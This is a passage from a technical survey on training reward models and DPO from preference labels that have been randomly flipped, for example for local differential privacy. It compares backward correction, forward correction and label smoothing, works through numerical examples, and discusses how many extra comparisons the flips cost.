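If the new weights exceed a fixed maximum size, it then scales them back to that size. The bracketed term is the model's predicted probability that the flipped label will name the first answer, so the weights stop drifting once the model's predictions match the flipped labels on average. Averaged over the flips, each step is 1 − 2f times the step the clean label would have produced.

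Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put the same correction into direct preference optimization and called the result robust DPO. The formula stays as it was, with the implicit reward gap in place of Δ. They describe its effect through gradient weights, which measure how strongly one comparison pushes the language model towards the labeled winner and away from the loser. In ordinary DPO the weight is σ(−Δ), which fades as the model comes to agree with the label. Robust DPO adds f/(1 − 2f) to this weight, and label smoothing, which practitioners call conservative DPO, subtracts f. At f = 0.2 the weights are:

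| Gap in favor of the labeled winner | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.19 |

Smoothing pushes the gap back down once it passes 1.39, whereas robust DPO always pushes it up. On a flipped label, robust DPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO would, and it relies on the more numerous true labels to outweigh this.

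The derivation does not depend on the logistic loss or the Bradley-Terry model, so the formula also works for other methods. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan apply it to separate reward models and to two relatives of DPO, SLiC with its hinge loss and IPO with its squared loss. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for a DPO variant that scores each segment of an answer separately.

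The correction also extends to raters who choose the best of K answers. The randomizer then keeps the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise reports one of the other answers at random. With four answers and ε = 1, the true choice is reported 48% of the time and each wrong answer 17% of the time. The corrected label gives the reported answer a weight of 2.75 and each of the other three −0.58, so the weights sum to one. For raters who rank all K answers, the 2024 paper gives a similar formula, but it subtracts the loss of every ranking other than the reported one. Four answers have 24 possible rankings and eight have 40,320, so computing the sum directly soon becomes impractical.

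### Unequal flip rates

Some labels flip more easily in one direction than in the other. Natarajan and colleagues' original result already covers this case, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, bring it to reward models. Their labels are ratings of single answers, such as likes, which a product can collect more easily than comparisons. Let μ be the chance that a like turns into a dislike and ν the chance that a dislike turns into a like. The corrected label is

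(z − ν)/(1 − μ − ν),

which reduces to the earlier formula when both rates equal f. The corrected loss for an observed like is

[(1 − ν)·(loss for a like) − μ·(loss for a dislike)]/(1 − μ − ν),

and the loss for an observed dislike swaps the two rates and the two losses.

Correction matters more when likes and dislikes flip at different rates, because ordinary training can then get even the majority preference wrong. Suppose 55% of users like an answer, and 30% of likes and 10% of dislikes are flipped. Only 43% of the observed labels are then likes. The corrected labels are 1.5 for a like and −0.17 for a dislike, which average to 0.55, the true share of likes.

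Pan and colleagues address accidental noise, so they don't know μ and ν and let both vary from answer to answer. They train a small network to estimate the rates using a few clean labels, which made up 5% of the training data in their main experiments. The network's estimates are used to compute a corrected label for each noisy rating. Training adjusts the estimates until the noisy answers, paired with their corrected labels, resemble the clean answers paired with theirs. They measure this resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. They then train the reward model on the corrected loss, using the estimated rates.

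The correction is unbiased only if the estimates of μ and ν are right, and it becomes unstable as μ + ν approaches one, because the denominator approaches zero. A developer who deliberately flips labels knows the rates and doesn't need to estimate them. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between two answers to future work, but the algebra would be the same for deliberate flips at known rates, with "first" and "second" in place of "like" and "dislike".

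### Why the loss has no lower bound

As the gap in favor of a single observed label grows, the term ℓ(Δ) falls towards zero and the bonus keeps growing, so the corrected loss keeps falling. At f = 0.2, the loss is about −1.7 at a gap of 5 and −17 at a gap of 50. Usual training also widens the gap on a label that the model already fits, but doing so can reduce the loss only by the small amount that remains.

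Preference data make this easy to exploit. Because raters typically compare a given answer with only one other, a flexible network can set the gap of almost every pair separately. Suppose that raters never make mistakes, f = 0.2, and the network has memorized its training labels, with a gap of 10 in favor of each observed winner. Its average corrected loss is −3.3, but its average loss on the clean labels is 2.0, because a fifth of the observed winners are really losers. Widening every gap to 100 improves the corrected loss to −33 but worsens the clean loss to 20.

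This is consistent with the proof that the correction is unbiased, because the proof holds the rewards fixed and averages over all possible flips. Over repeated random flips of the same clean labels, the memorizing network's corrected loss would average 2.0. But training chooses rewards that give a low corrected loss on one particular set of flips, so the rewards depend on the flips and the errors no longer cancel. This effect can be greatest where gaps are large, because the noise that flips add to each label's corrected loss is proportional to the gap. At f = 0.2, the noise's standard deviation is two thirds of the gap.

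The loss can fall without limit even if the network doesn't fit every label. If training scales up all the rewards together, the labels that agree with the model lower the loss and those that disagree raise it. Once the reward gaps are large, the loss keeps falling if the total gap on the disagreeing labels is less than f/(1 − f) times the total on the agreeing ones, which is a quarter at f = 0.2. A large network will probably find rewards that meet this condition, but a small linear model trained on many comparisons rarely will, because raters' own mistakes add to the disagreement.

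If the observed winner's share of a pair's labels exceeds 1 − f, the average corrected label exceeds one and no finite reward gap fits it. This always happens with a single label, and collecting more labels per pair reduces the problem slowly. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, it happens to 22% of pairs with ten labels each and about 7% of pairs with a hundred.

Overstating f can cause the same problem even with unlimited data. If the true flip probability is 0.2 and the developer corrects for 0.3, perhaps to allow for raters' mistakes as well, a pair with p = 0.9 gets an average corrected label of 1.1.

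Han, Niu and colleagues (2018) write in *Pumpout* that negative losses make deep networks overfit under backward correction. Lukasik and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their corrected networks were poorly calibrated and became more confident in wrong labels as well as right ones. Both groups studied classifiers, but reward models seem at least as prone to this overfitting because each pair has so few labels.

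### Keeping the gaps finite

The theoretical guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out the problem. Natarajan and colleagues assume a bounded loss, and both preference papers limit the size of the model's parameters and rewards. The loss then has a minimum, but on memorized labels the model goes to the limit, so the choice of limit determines the gaps. A penalty on the squared weights acts as a softer limit. In a linear model, it always restores a minimum because it grows faster than the bonus, which is linear in the gap.

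Other remedies change the loss itself, and some of them undo the correction. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests mixing the table of flip probabilities with one that has no flips and inverting the result. For two labels, this means correcting for a smaller f. If the true f is 0.2 and the developer corrects for 0.1, the pair with p = 0.9 gets a gap of 1.39, which is between the 1.05 from usual training and the true 2.20. The bonus per unit of gap is smaller, but the loss still has no lower bound.

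Han and colleagues consider setting an example's loss to zero when it turns negative, then go further and partly reverse the training step on such examples. Zeroing would be a poor choice for preference labels. At f = 0.2 the corrected loss reaches zero at a gap of 0.97, beyond which only labels for the other answer affect training. The pair with p = 0.9 would end up with a gap of 0.97, which is worse than with no correction.

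Limiting the average loss is safer than limiting each label's loss, because the effects of the flips can cancel on average only if some labels have negative losses. *Label Noise* (2023) develops this idea mainly for forward correction, where noisy labels imply a minimum average loss that even the best model can't beat, so training should not push below it. For backward correction, the average estimates a clean loss, which is never negative, so an average training loss well below zero is a clear sign that the network is fitting the flips.

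Squared losses don't have this problem. IPO trains the scaled gap towards 1/2, and correcting its loss only moves that target to 1/(2(1 − 2f)), or 0.83 at f = 0.2. A network can still memorize flipped labels, but making the gaps infinite doesn't minimize the loss.

The remaining option is to stop training early. Han and colleagues note that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual examples, so a model whose training stops in time has learned more from the raters' preferences than from the random flips. Pan and colleagues also used early stopping. The one-pass method of Chowdhury and colleagues has a firmer justification. Each label is used only once, so the weights do not yet depend on whether it was flipped, and the update is correct on average. This no longer holds on a second pass over the same labels.

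A developer can decide when to stop training without clean labels, by computing the corrected loss on flipped labels held out from training. This loss is still an unbiased estimate of the clean loss because the model was not trained on those flips. The estimate is noisy, particularly when f is close to one half, so the held-out set has to be larger than it would be with clean labels.

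## Building the flips into the model's predictions

Forward correction leaves the label as it is and changes the prediction that training compares with it. The reward model predicts what the rater chose, and the known flip probability f is used to turn this into a prediction of the label after any flip. With unlimited data, this method finds the same true gaps as backward correction. Its loss has a lower bound, and a single flipped label can have only a limited effect on training. But the loss is no longer convex, and a reward model that is confidently wrong learns slowly from the labels that contradict it.

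### The forward-corrected loss

Let Δ be the reward gap in favor of the answer that the observed label names. The label can name that answer because the rater chose it and the label survived, or because the rater chose the other one and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

−log[(1 − f)σ(Δ) + fσ(−Δ)].

For the earlier pair with scores 1.5 and 0.5 and f = 0.25, the model predicts that 62% of labels will name the first answer after flipping. The loss is 0.49 if the label names the first answer and 0.96 if it names the second. A flip therefore changes the loss by 0.47, compared with 1 under usual training and 2 under backward correction.

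To see where the loss is lowest, take one pair with a very large number of labels, of which a share q name the first answer. Write m = f + (1 − 2f)σ(Δ) for the model's prediction of that share, with Δ now the first answer's gap over the second. The average loss is

−q·log m − (1 − q)·log(1 − m),

which is lowest at m = q. Since q = f + (1 − 2f)p, this means σ(Δ) = p, so the learned gap is the true one. *Label Noise* gives a general version of the argument. It works for any loss that rewards honest probabilities, as long as the noise never maps two different clean probabilities to the same noisy one.

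### Where the loss came from

An early version appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the founding papers of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They calculated the reward model's predictions by assuming "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random response names the wrong clip half the time, so this corresponds to f = 0.05, and the predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ).

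Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. They list this assumption among several changes they found helpful in early experiments. Their published ablations remove other parts of the method one at a time but never remove this assumption, so the paper doesn't show how much it helped.

The name "forward" comes from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, which multiplies a classifier's predictions by the table of flip probabilities. An earlier method tried to learn such a table as an extra layer of the network, which was hard to train. Forward correction did better than backward correction in the paper's experiments, which the paper attributes partly to not having to invert the table. A decade later, *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyzes forward correction because it is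 more stable in training and more widely used.

Wang and colleagues reached the same loss for reward models in 2026 by another route. They started from the formula that links the shrunken gap to the true one and substituted it into the ordinary logistic loss. With a = f/(1 − f), their "unbiased reward model" loss is

−log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)].

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − f gives the probability inside the forward-corrected loss, so the two losses differ only by the constant −log(1 − f). The paper also gives a DPO version.

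The constant has no effect on training at a fixed *f*, but it matters to a developer who doesn't know *f* and wants to choose it by comparing losses on held-out labels. Without the constant, raising *a* lowers the loss on every label regardless of the data, so the comparison would always favor the highest rate. The full forward-corrected loss avoids this problem because it is a proper likelihood of the observed labels.

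### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Researchers use "unbiased" for two different losses. Wang and colleagues use it for the forward-corrected loss. In their 2024 paper on robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues write down the same likelihood but say that it introduces bias, and they call only the backward-corrected loss unbiased.

For any fixed rewards, the backward-corrected loss averages to the clean loss over the random flips. The forward-corrected loss matches the clean loss only in the location of its minimum. In the example above, if the rater chose the first answer, the forward-corrected loss averages about 0.60, while the clean loss is 0.31. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* proves both properties and describes the forward one as weaker. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) wrongly says that both corrected losses equal the clean loss on average, and for the forward loss it cites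 a theorem that covers only the minimum.

Forward and backward correction can lead to different rewards when no setting of the reward model fits the true preferences. Backward correction still aims for the rewards the same model would have learned from clean labels, while forward correction aims for the rewards that best predict the flipped labels.

Forward correction predicts smaller log odds for a flipped label than for the rater's real choice. In their 2023 paper, Chowdhury and colleagues also object that this makes the likelihood a poor basis for estimating rewards. This seems mistaken, because the flips shrink the log odds of the labels by exactly the same amount, so the estimated rewards keep their full size.

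The 2024 paper also shows that the label-smoothing loss is always at least as large as the forward-corrected loss. But smoothing shrinks the gaps further while forward correction restores them, so this bound does not make smoothing a cautious approximation to forward correction.

### How implausible labels lose their influence

The gradient shows what forward correction does with a label that the model finds hard to believe. In usual training, a label's gradient weight, or the strength of its push on the two rewards, is σ(−Δ). In forward correction it is

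σ(−Δ) − π,

where π is the probability, given the model's current rewards, that this particular label was flipped. By Bayes' rule,

π = fσ(−Δ)/[(1 − f)σ(Δ) + fσ(−Δ)].

Label smoothing and backward correction change every label's weight by the same amount, whereas forward correction subtracts more from labels that look more suspicious. At f = 0.2 the numbers are:

| Gap in favor of the labeled winner | Chance that the label was flipped (π) | Usual weight | Backward weight | Forward weight |
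|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 97% | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 65% | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

A label that contradicts a reward gap of 5 is almost certainly a flip if the model is right, and it has almost no effect on the model. Wang and colleagues point out that usual training instead gives such labels the most weight.

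The weight is largest when the gap against the label is half of log((1 − f)/f), the ceiling from usual training. For randomized response, this is ε/2. At f = 0.2, the largest weight is one third, at a gap of −0.69. At f = 0.4, the largest weight is only 0.10, so training would be much slower at the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a version that multiplies the loss by a constant to make the largest weight 1.

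The loss for any label lies between −log(1 − f) and −log f, which is 0.22 to 1.61 at f = 0.2. This bound removes the main danger of backward correction. If a network widens the gap on a memorized label from 5 to 50, its backward-corrected loss falls by about 15, but its forward-corrected loss by only 0.005.

A network can still memorize the flips, because an infinite gap minimizes the loss on a pair with only one label. At f = 0.2, a network that memorizes every label gets an average loss near 0.22, whereas one that perfectly predicted the unflipped labels of raters who never err would get 0.50.

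The fading weights also have a drawback, because a label that contradicts the model can be correct. Suppose the model has a gap of −5 for a pair whose true gap is 5. After flipping, about 80% of the labels still contradict the model, but their combined push is more than fifty times weaker than under usual training. This shouldn't cause much trouble for a new reward model, which usually starts with small gaps. It is a bigger concern when a developer continues training an existing, confident reward model on flipped labels from a new group of raters.

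### Non-convexity and the condition on ε

For a single label, the forward-corrected loss curves upwards only while the gap against the label is less than half the ceiling. Beyond that, it curves downwards and flattens out, so training can get stuck at the wrong solution.

Take a model with one feature, one weight w, and two labels, with f = 0.2. In one pair the labeled winner has 10 more units of the feature than the loser, and in the other it has 1 unit less. The reward gaps in favor of the labeled winners are 10w and −w. Training that starts at w = 0 finds the best weight, which is about 0.31. But if training starts at w = −1, the first label looks like a near-certain flip and has almost no influence, so the second label pushes the weight towards minus infinity.

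Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for forward correction with linear rewards, but only when ε > 2LB, where L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. Rewards must lie between −LB and LB, so the gap between two answers' rewards is at most 2LB.

The condition comes from the curvature. With σ′(x) = σ(x)σ(−x), the second derivative of the loss for one label is

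σ′(Δ) − σ′(Δ + ε),

which is positive only when Δ > −ε/2. For every possible label to meet this requirement, the largest gap has to be below ε/2. That would make the condition ε > 4LB rather than 2LB. The paper's appendix states the largest gap only up to a constant factor, which probably explains the discrepancy.

Either version excludes most useful privacy levels. If reward gaps can reach 4, the curvature requirement is ε > 8, which means flipping about one label in 3,000.

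However, only the proof requires this condition, and the labels can still identify the weights without it. The proof uses strong convexity to show that the estimated weights must be close to the true weights if the gradient at the true weights is small. Strong convexity is sufficient for this, but the estimator can work without it. For any f below one half, the observed probability f + (1 − 2f)σ(Δ) strictly increases with Δ, so different gaps give different label probabilities. The same appendix shows that the gradient at the true weights averages zero, and that calculation holds for every ε. If the weights are bounded and the comparisons cover enough different features, the weights that minimize the loss approach the true weights as the data grow, even at ε = 0.5.

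Because the forward-corrected loss isn't convex, training isn't guaranteed to find this lowest point. For one pair with many labels, the average loss still falls steadily towards its minimum from both sides, provided the observed share lies between f and 1 − f. Local minima can appear when many pairs share the same weights. With a linear reward model, a developer could first find the backward-corrected solution, which is a convex problem, and continue from there with the forward-corrected loss. With a large network, even the ordinary logistic loss isn't convex in the network's weights, so the forward-corrected loss's non-convexity matters less.

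### Which correction makes better use of the labels

When raters compare one pair many times, the two corrections give the same estimate. Both set the gap Δ so that f + (1 − 2f)σ(Δ) equals the observed share of wins.

They differ when many pairs share the same weights, as in any real reward model. For a linear model, backward correction adds up the differences between observed labels and predicted probabilities, each multiplied by the pair's feature difference, and sets the total to zero. Forward correction does the same but also multiplies each term by

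p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)],

the variance of the clean label divided by the variance of the flipped one. At f = 0.2 this factor is 1 for two equally good answers, 0.53 at a gap of 2, and 0.11 at a gap of 4. When the gap is wide, raters almost always agree, so nearly all the variation in the flipped labels comes from the randomizer. Forward correction gives these noisy comparisons little weight. By the standard theory of maximum likelihood, these are the best possible weights in large samples, as long as the model and f are both right.

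The benefit depends on how widely the gaps vary. Suppose f = 0.2, the model has one weight, and the true gaps follow a normal distribution. Backward correction then needs about 8% more comparisons than forward correction to reach the same precision if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and about 59% more if it is 2.

Mixing close and obvious pairs can make the difference much larger. If half the pairs have a true gap of 1 and half have a gap of 4, backward correction needs two and a half times as many comparisons. Discarding all the obvious pairs would more than halve backward correction's variance, even though it would leave only half the data.

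Forward correction is the more precise method in large samples, even though its published error bound is larger. In the 2023 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues, the bound for forward correction contains the factor (e^(ε+2LB) + 1)/(e^(ε−2LB) − 1), while the bound for backward correction contains (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 3 and 2LB = 1, these factors are 8.7 and 1.1. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, and the one for forward correction is larger because the proof has to allow for weak curvature. The large-sample result is only weak evidence about a network that has memorized its labels.

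### What happens if the assumed rate is wrong

A developer who flips labels on purpose knows the flip rate f, but might still assume a higher value as a safety margin or to allow for raters' mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that forward correction still reaches what they call the unbiased optimal solution if the assumed rate is at least as high as the true one.

They also ran a small simulation with one pair and true flip rates f of 0.2 and 0.4. With standard training, the predicted win rate converged to 1 − f. The loss set for 0.2 worked when the true rate was 0.2, and the loss set for 0.4 worked at both rates. They therefore suggest that when noise varies from pair to pair, a developer can use a single rate at least as high as the highest flip rate of any pair.

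Their proof assumes that the better answer always wins when labels are clean. The true gap is then infinite, so a method that exaggerates gaps still arrives at the right answer. Bradley-Terry raters have graded preferences, and for them the result fails. If the true flip probability is f and the assumed one is g, a pair fitted exactly gets the gap at which

σ(Δ) = (q − g)/(1 − 2g).

If g is too high, gaps come out too large, and once q reaches 1 − g there is no finite solution. With a true f of 0.1, the learned gaps are:

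| Assumed rate g | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 75–25 | Raters split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual training) | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.61 | Infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | Infinite | Infinite |

Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1 raises the gap for a 60–40 split from 0.41 to 0.55. It makes the gap infinite for every pair on which at least 87.5% of raters agree, including a 90–10 split. Wang and colleagues derive the condition for a finite gap in a proof about classification. The losing answer's share of the observed labels must be larger than the assumed flip rate. In the 90–10 case this share is 18%, below the assumed 20%.

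Backward correction leads to the same equation for a single pair. In practice, though, too high a flip rate does more damage with this method because its loss has no lower bound.

Assuming too high a flip rate can also put answers in the wrong order, in the opposite direction from usual training. Suppose B has a true reward of 4, A has 3.8, D has 2 and C has 0, and raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. If the true f is 0.2 and the assumed rate is 0.25, the learned gaps between B and D and between D and C add up to 6.2. The learned gap between A and C is infinite, so the model ranks A above B.

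Wang and colleagues' result is still useful where one answer is plainly correct, as in a mathematics problem with a known solution, because an exaggerated gap does little harm there. Their reward models also did well on ordinary preference data, as a later section reports. But when deliberately flipped labels concern matters of taste or degree, a safety margin introduces an error that the developer could have avoided by using the known f.

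### Combining deliberate flips with raters' errors

Raters make their own mistakes before the randomizer sees their labels. Suppose a rater picks the wrong answer by accident with probability f₁, on every kind of pair, and the randomizer then flips the label with probability f₂. The final label is wrong if exactly one of these happens, so the combined rate is

f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁) = f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂.

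Rates of 25% and 40% combine to 45%, not 65%, because some flips undo mistakes. Each rate f multiplies the difference between the answers' win rates by 1 − 2f. Here the factors are 0.5 and 0.2, so a tenth of the original difference remains.

The formula holds only if the two kinds of error are independent. A randomizer guarantees this because it doesn't depend on the rater or the pair. Two raters' errors, however, often aren't independent. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida et al., 2026) used the same formula to predict how often two experts would disagree if each made random errors around a numerical score. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals by their electronic band structures. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than the formula predicted, which fits the paper's conclusion that the experts shared a criterion missing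 from the score.

Whether to correct for f₂ or the combined rate depends on what the developer wants to recover. Correcting for f₂ alone recovers the raters' answers, including their mistakes. Correcting for the combined rate also removes accidental mistakes, but only those equally common on easy and hard pairs. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for errors that become rarer as the reward gap grows, so adding them to the flip rate counts them twice.

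The constant part is easy to overestimate. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy, but much of this could be disagreement over close pairs. Okabe and colleagues found that 21% of the votes collected with their training labels disagreed with the numerical score, but when they fitted a reward model with an explicit term for reversed labels, the estimated share of reversals was only about 5%.

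*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to model unreliable raters. One gives each rater a fixed probability of reporting the wrong answer, which is forward correction with a separate f for each rater. The other multiplies the reward gap by a number for each rater, so even a careless rater is nearly always right when the gap is large enough. A developer could use the second model for the raters' own errors and then apply the known deliberate flips to the resulting probability.

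Pairs in which one answer is clearly better can be used to estimate the constant error rate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* estimates unknown flip rates in a similar way, from examples whose true class is certain, because any wrong labels on them must come from noise. If f₂ = 0.25 and the better answer wins 70% of the labels after flipping, the combined rate is 0.30 and the raters' own rate is 0.10. If some of the pairs aren't obvious, honest disagreement will make the estimate too high.

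### The four losses compared

This table uses f = 0.2. The target gap is for a pair on which 90% of raters prefer the first answer. The last column gives a label's gradient weight as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong.

| Training method | Target gap (true gap 2.20) | Convex in the gap? | Lowest possible loss per label | Weight of a very implausible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 1.05 | Yes | 0 | Rises to 1 |
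| Label smoothing | 0.59 | Yes | 0.50 | Rises to 0.8 |
| Backward correction | 2.20 | Yes | None | Rises to 1.33 |
| Forward correction | 2.20 | Only while the gap against the label is below 0.69 | 0.22 | Falls to 0 |

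## How many more comparisons are needed

Correcting for flips removes the bias they cause, but only more comparisons can reduce the noise. If each label is flipped with probability f, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons to match the accuracy of clean labels on pairs that divide raters almost evenly. This is 4 times as many at f = 0.25 and 25 times as many at f = 0.4. No other loss function, and no other randomizer with the same local privacy guarantee, can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The multiplier is the same whether the goal is to estimate reward gaps, rank answers or train a good language model, although these goals require very different numbers of clean comparisons.

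### The price of one corrected label

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefer the first. Backward correction turns each flipped label z into (z − f)/(1 − 2f), and the average of these corrected labels estimates p. The flipped label has variance q(1 − q), where q is the first answer's chance of winning after flipping. Dividing a quantity by 1 − 2f divides its variance by (1 − 2f)², so the corrected label has variance

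q(1 − q)/(1 − 2f)².

A clean label has variance p(1 − p). When raters split almost evenly, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both close to 1/4, and the ratio of the two variances is 1/(1 − 2f)². The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this ratio is also the number of flipped labels needed to match the precision of one clean label. The last column below gives the number of labels needed to estimate an even split to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

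| Flip probability f | Flipped labels per clean label | Labels for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 600 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1,537 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 9,604 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 38,416 |

The row for f = 0.25 matches Warner's figure of 400 randomized respondents for every 100 truthful ones. The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as f approaches one half, quadrupling between f = 0.4 and f = 0.45. If the number of labels is fixed, the error instead grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), so it doubles at f = 0.25 and is five times as large at f = 0.4.

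In terms of the privacy budget ε, the numbers are:

| Privacy budget ε | Flip probability f | Flipped labels per clean label | Clean labels that 10,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 4.7 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 17 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 400 | 25 |

For small ε the price is close to 4/ε², so halving the budget quadruples the number of comparisons.

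The extra comparisons would be needed even without the correction. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first answer and a developer only wants to know which answer most of them prefer. A simple majority vote, which uses no correction, is wrong about 2% of the time with 100 clean labels. At f = 0.25, the first answer wins only 55% of the labels, and the vote is wrong about 16% of the time. Bringing the error back to about 2% takes 400 flipped labels, four times as many.

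Rearranging the variance formula in Xu and colleagues shows that flipping adds the same amount, f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)², to the variance for every pair. Clean labels on a one-sided pair have little variance, so flipping increases it by a larger proportion, as the next section explains.

### When raters choose different budgets

Some raters may want more privacy than others, so f can vary between raters. After correction, a label with a large f is much noisier than one with a small f, which makes a plain average inefficient. Xu and colleagues weight each corrected label by (1 − 2f)², which is nearly the best possible weight. The exact best weight also depends on p, which the platform doesn't know, but the part of the variance that depends on p is small. At ε = 1 and p = 0.75, it is about a nineteenth of the part their weight accounts for.

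The weights can matter a great deal. For example, 100 labels on a near-even pair, half with f = 0.1 and half with f = 0.4, are worth 34 clean labels with the weights and fewer than 8 without them. The 50 less noisy labels are worth 32 on their own, so a developer who plans to average all 100 equally would do better to discard the noisier half.

### Why a cleverer method doesn't help

The Fisher information in a label measures how precisely the label can determine p. For a single pair, a flipped label has Fisher information (1 − 2f)²/[q(1 − q)]. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of p from n labels can have a variance below q(1 − q)/[n(1 − 2f)²]. The average of the corrected labels has exactly this variance.

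Changing the randomizer wouldn't help either. Weng and colleagues cite a result that any randomizer that gives a two-valued label the local guarantee ε is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing of its output. That processing can't add information about the rater's choice and can easily lose some. Xu and colleagues also tested labels with Laplace noise, a common way to make numbers private. At ε = 1, this noise gives a near-even label a variance of 2.25, against 1.17 for a corrected flipped label, so it requires almost twice as many comparisons. It also led to larger errors in the estimated scores in their simulations.

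A reward model shares its weights across many pairs, so it needs a more general argument. In their 2023 paper on private reward estimation, Chowdhury and colleagues prove bounds for a linear reward, a weighted sum of d known features. They measure the squared error as the average, over the n collected pairs, of the squared mistake in the predicted reward gap. To this they add λ times the squared error in the weights themselves, where λ is a small positive constant. For large enough n, the expected squared error of any method with local label privacy is at least a constant times

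d/n + d/[(e^ε − 1)²n].

The first term is the cost of learning d weights from clean labels, and the second is the cost of privacy.

The proof reduces estimating the weights to identifying the true weight vector from a set of candidates. The size of this set grows exponentially in d, and any two candidates are between h/2 and h apart on the error measure above. If a method could estimate the weights with an error much smaller than h, it could always tell which candidate was the true one.

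A method can tell two candidates apart only if they produce different distributions of labels. The proof measures this difference with the KL divergence, which is at most nh² for n clean labels. Under local privacy, an inequality by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright limits the divergence to about (e^ε − 1)²nh², whichever randomizer produces the reports. By Fano's lemma, a standard result of information theory, no method can reliably pick the right candidate unless the divergence is at least comparable to d. The divergence is smaller than that when h² is a small multiple of d/[(e^ε − 1)²n], so every method must sometimes make a squared error of about that size.

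The argument does not depend on a particular loss function, so it also covers neural networks and methods nobody has invented yet. But it concerns the worst case. A developer who already knows a lot about the rewards has fewer weights to learn and so needs fewer comparisons, with or without flips.

### How close the corrections come

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the backward-corrected loss nearly reaches this limit. With probability at least 1 − α, its error (this time not squared) is at most

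(C/γ) · [(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)] · √((d + log(1/α))/n) + C′B√λ.

Here C and C′ are fixed constants that the paper doesn't calculate, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The factor in square brackets is the price of flipping. Since f = 1/(1 + e^ε),

1 − 2f = (e^ε + 1 − 2)/(e^ε + 1) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

so the factor equals 1/(1 − 2f). Its square multiplies the number of comparisons, as it did for a single pair.

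Relative to clean labels, the lower bound multiplies the squared error by 1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)², and the upper bound multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2f)². The upper bound's multiplier is never more than five times the lower bound's, at any ε.

When raters choose the best of K answers, the factor that accounts for randomizing the labels in a similar bound is (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, its square is 11 for four answers, compared with 4.7 for two. A choice among four answers also provides more information than a single comparison, so the bound doesn't show which format is more efficient.

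Forward correction reaches the same rate. The 2023 paper could prove an error bound for it only at large ε, and the previous section argued that this was a limitation of the proof. In December 2025, Weng and colleagues confirmed this with a proof that works for every ε above zero and takes three steps:

1. They treat the flipped labels as ordinary data from a known family of models. A standard theorem then says that the best-fitting model predicts the flipped win rates with an average squared error of about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate models.
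2. Two models whose flipped win rates differ by some amount have clean win rates that differ by 1/(1 − 2f) times as much, because q = f + (1 − 2f)p.
3. The average squared error in the clean win rates is therefore about log(M)/[(1 − 2f)²n].

The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex, but it does assume that the true model is among the candidates and that training finds the best-fitting one, which isn't guaranteed for a non-convex loss. Under these assumptions, the numbers of comparisons the two corrections need differ by at most a constant factor. That factor can still matter. In the earlier example, backward correction needed two and a half times as many comparisons.

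### The constant for the reward range

The constant γ in the upper bound is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap the model allows. Because 1/γ grows exponentially with that gap, the guarantee can be useless for planning.

| Largest possible gap | 1/γ | Comparisons the bound requires, relative to gaps near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 57 | 200 |
| 6 | 405 | 10,000 |

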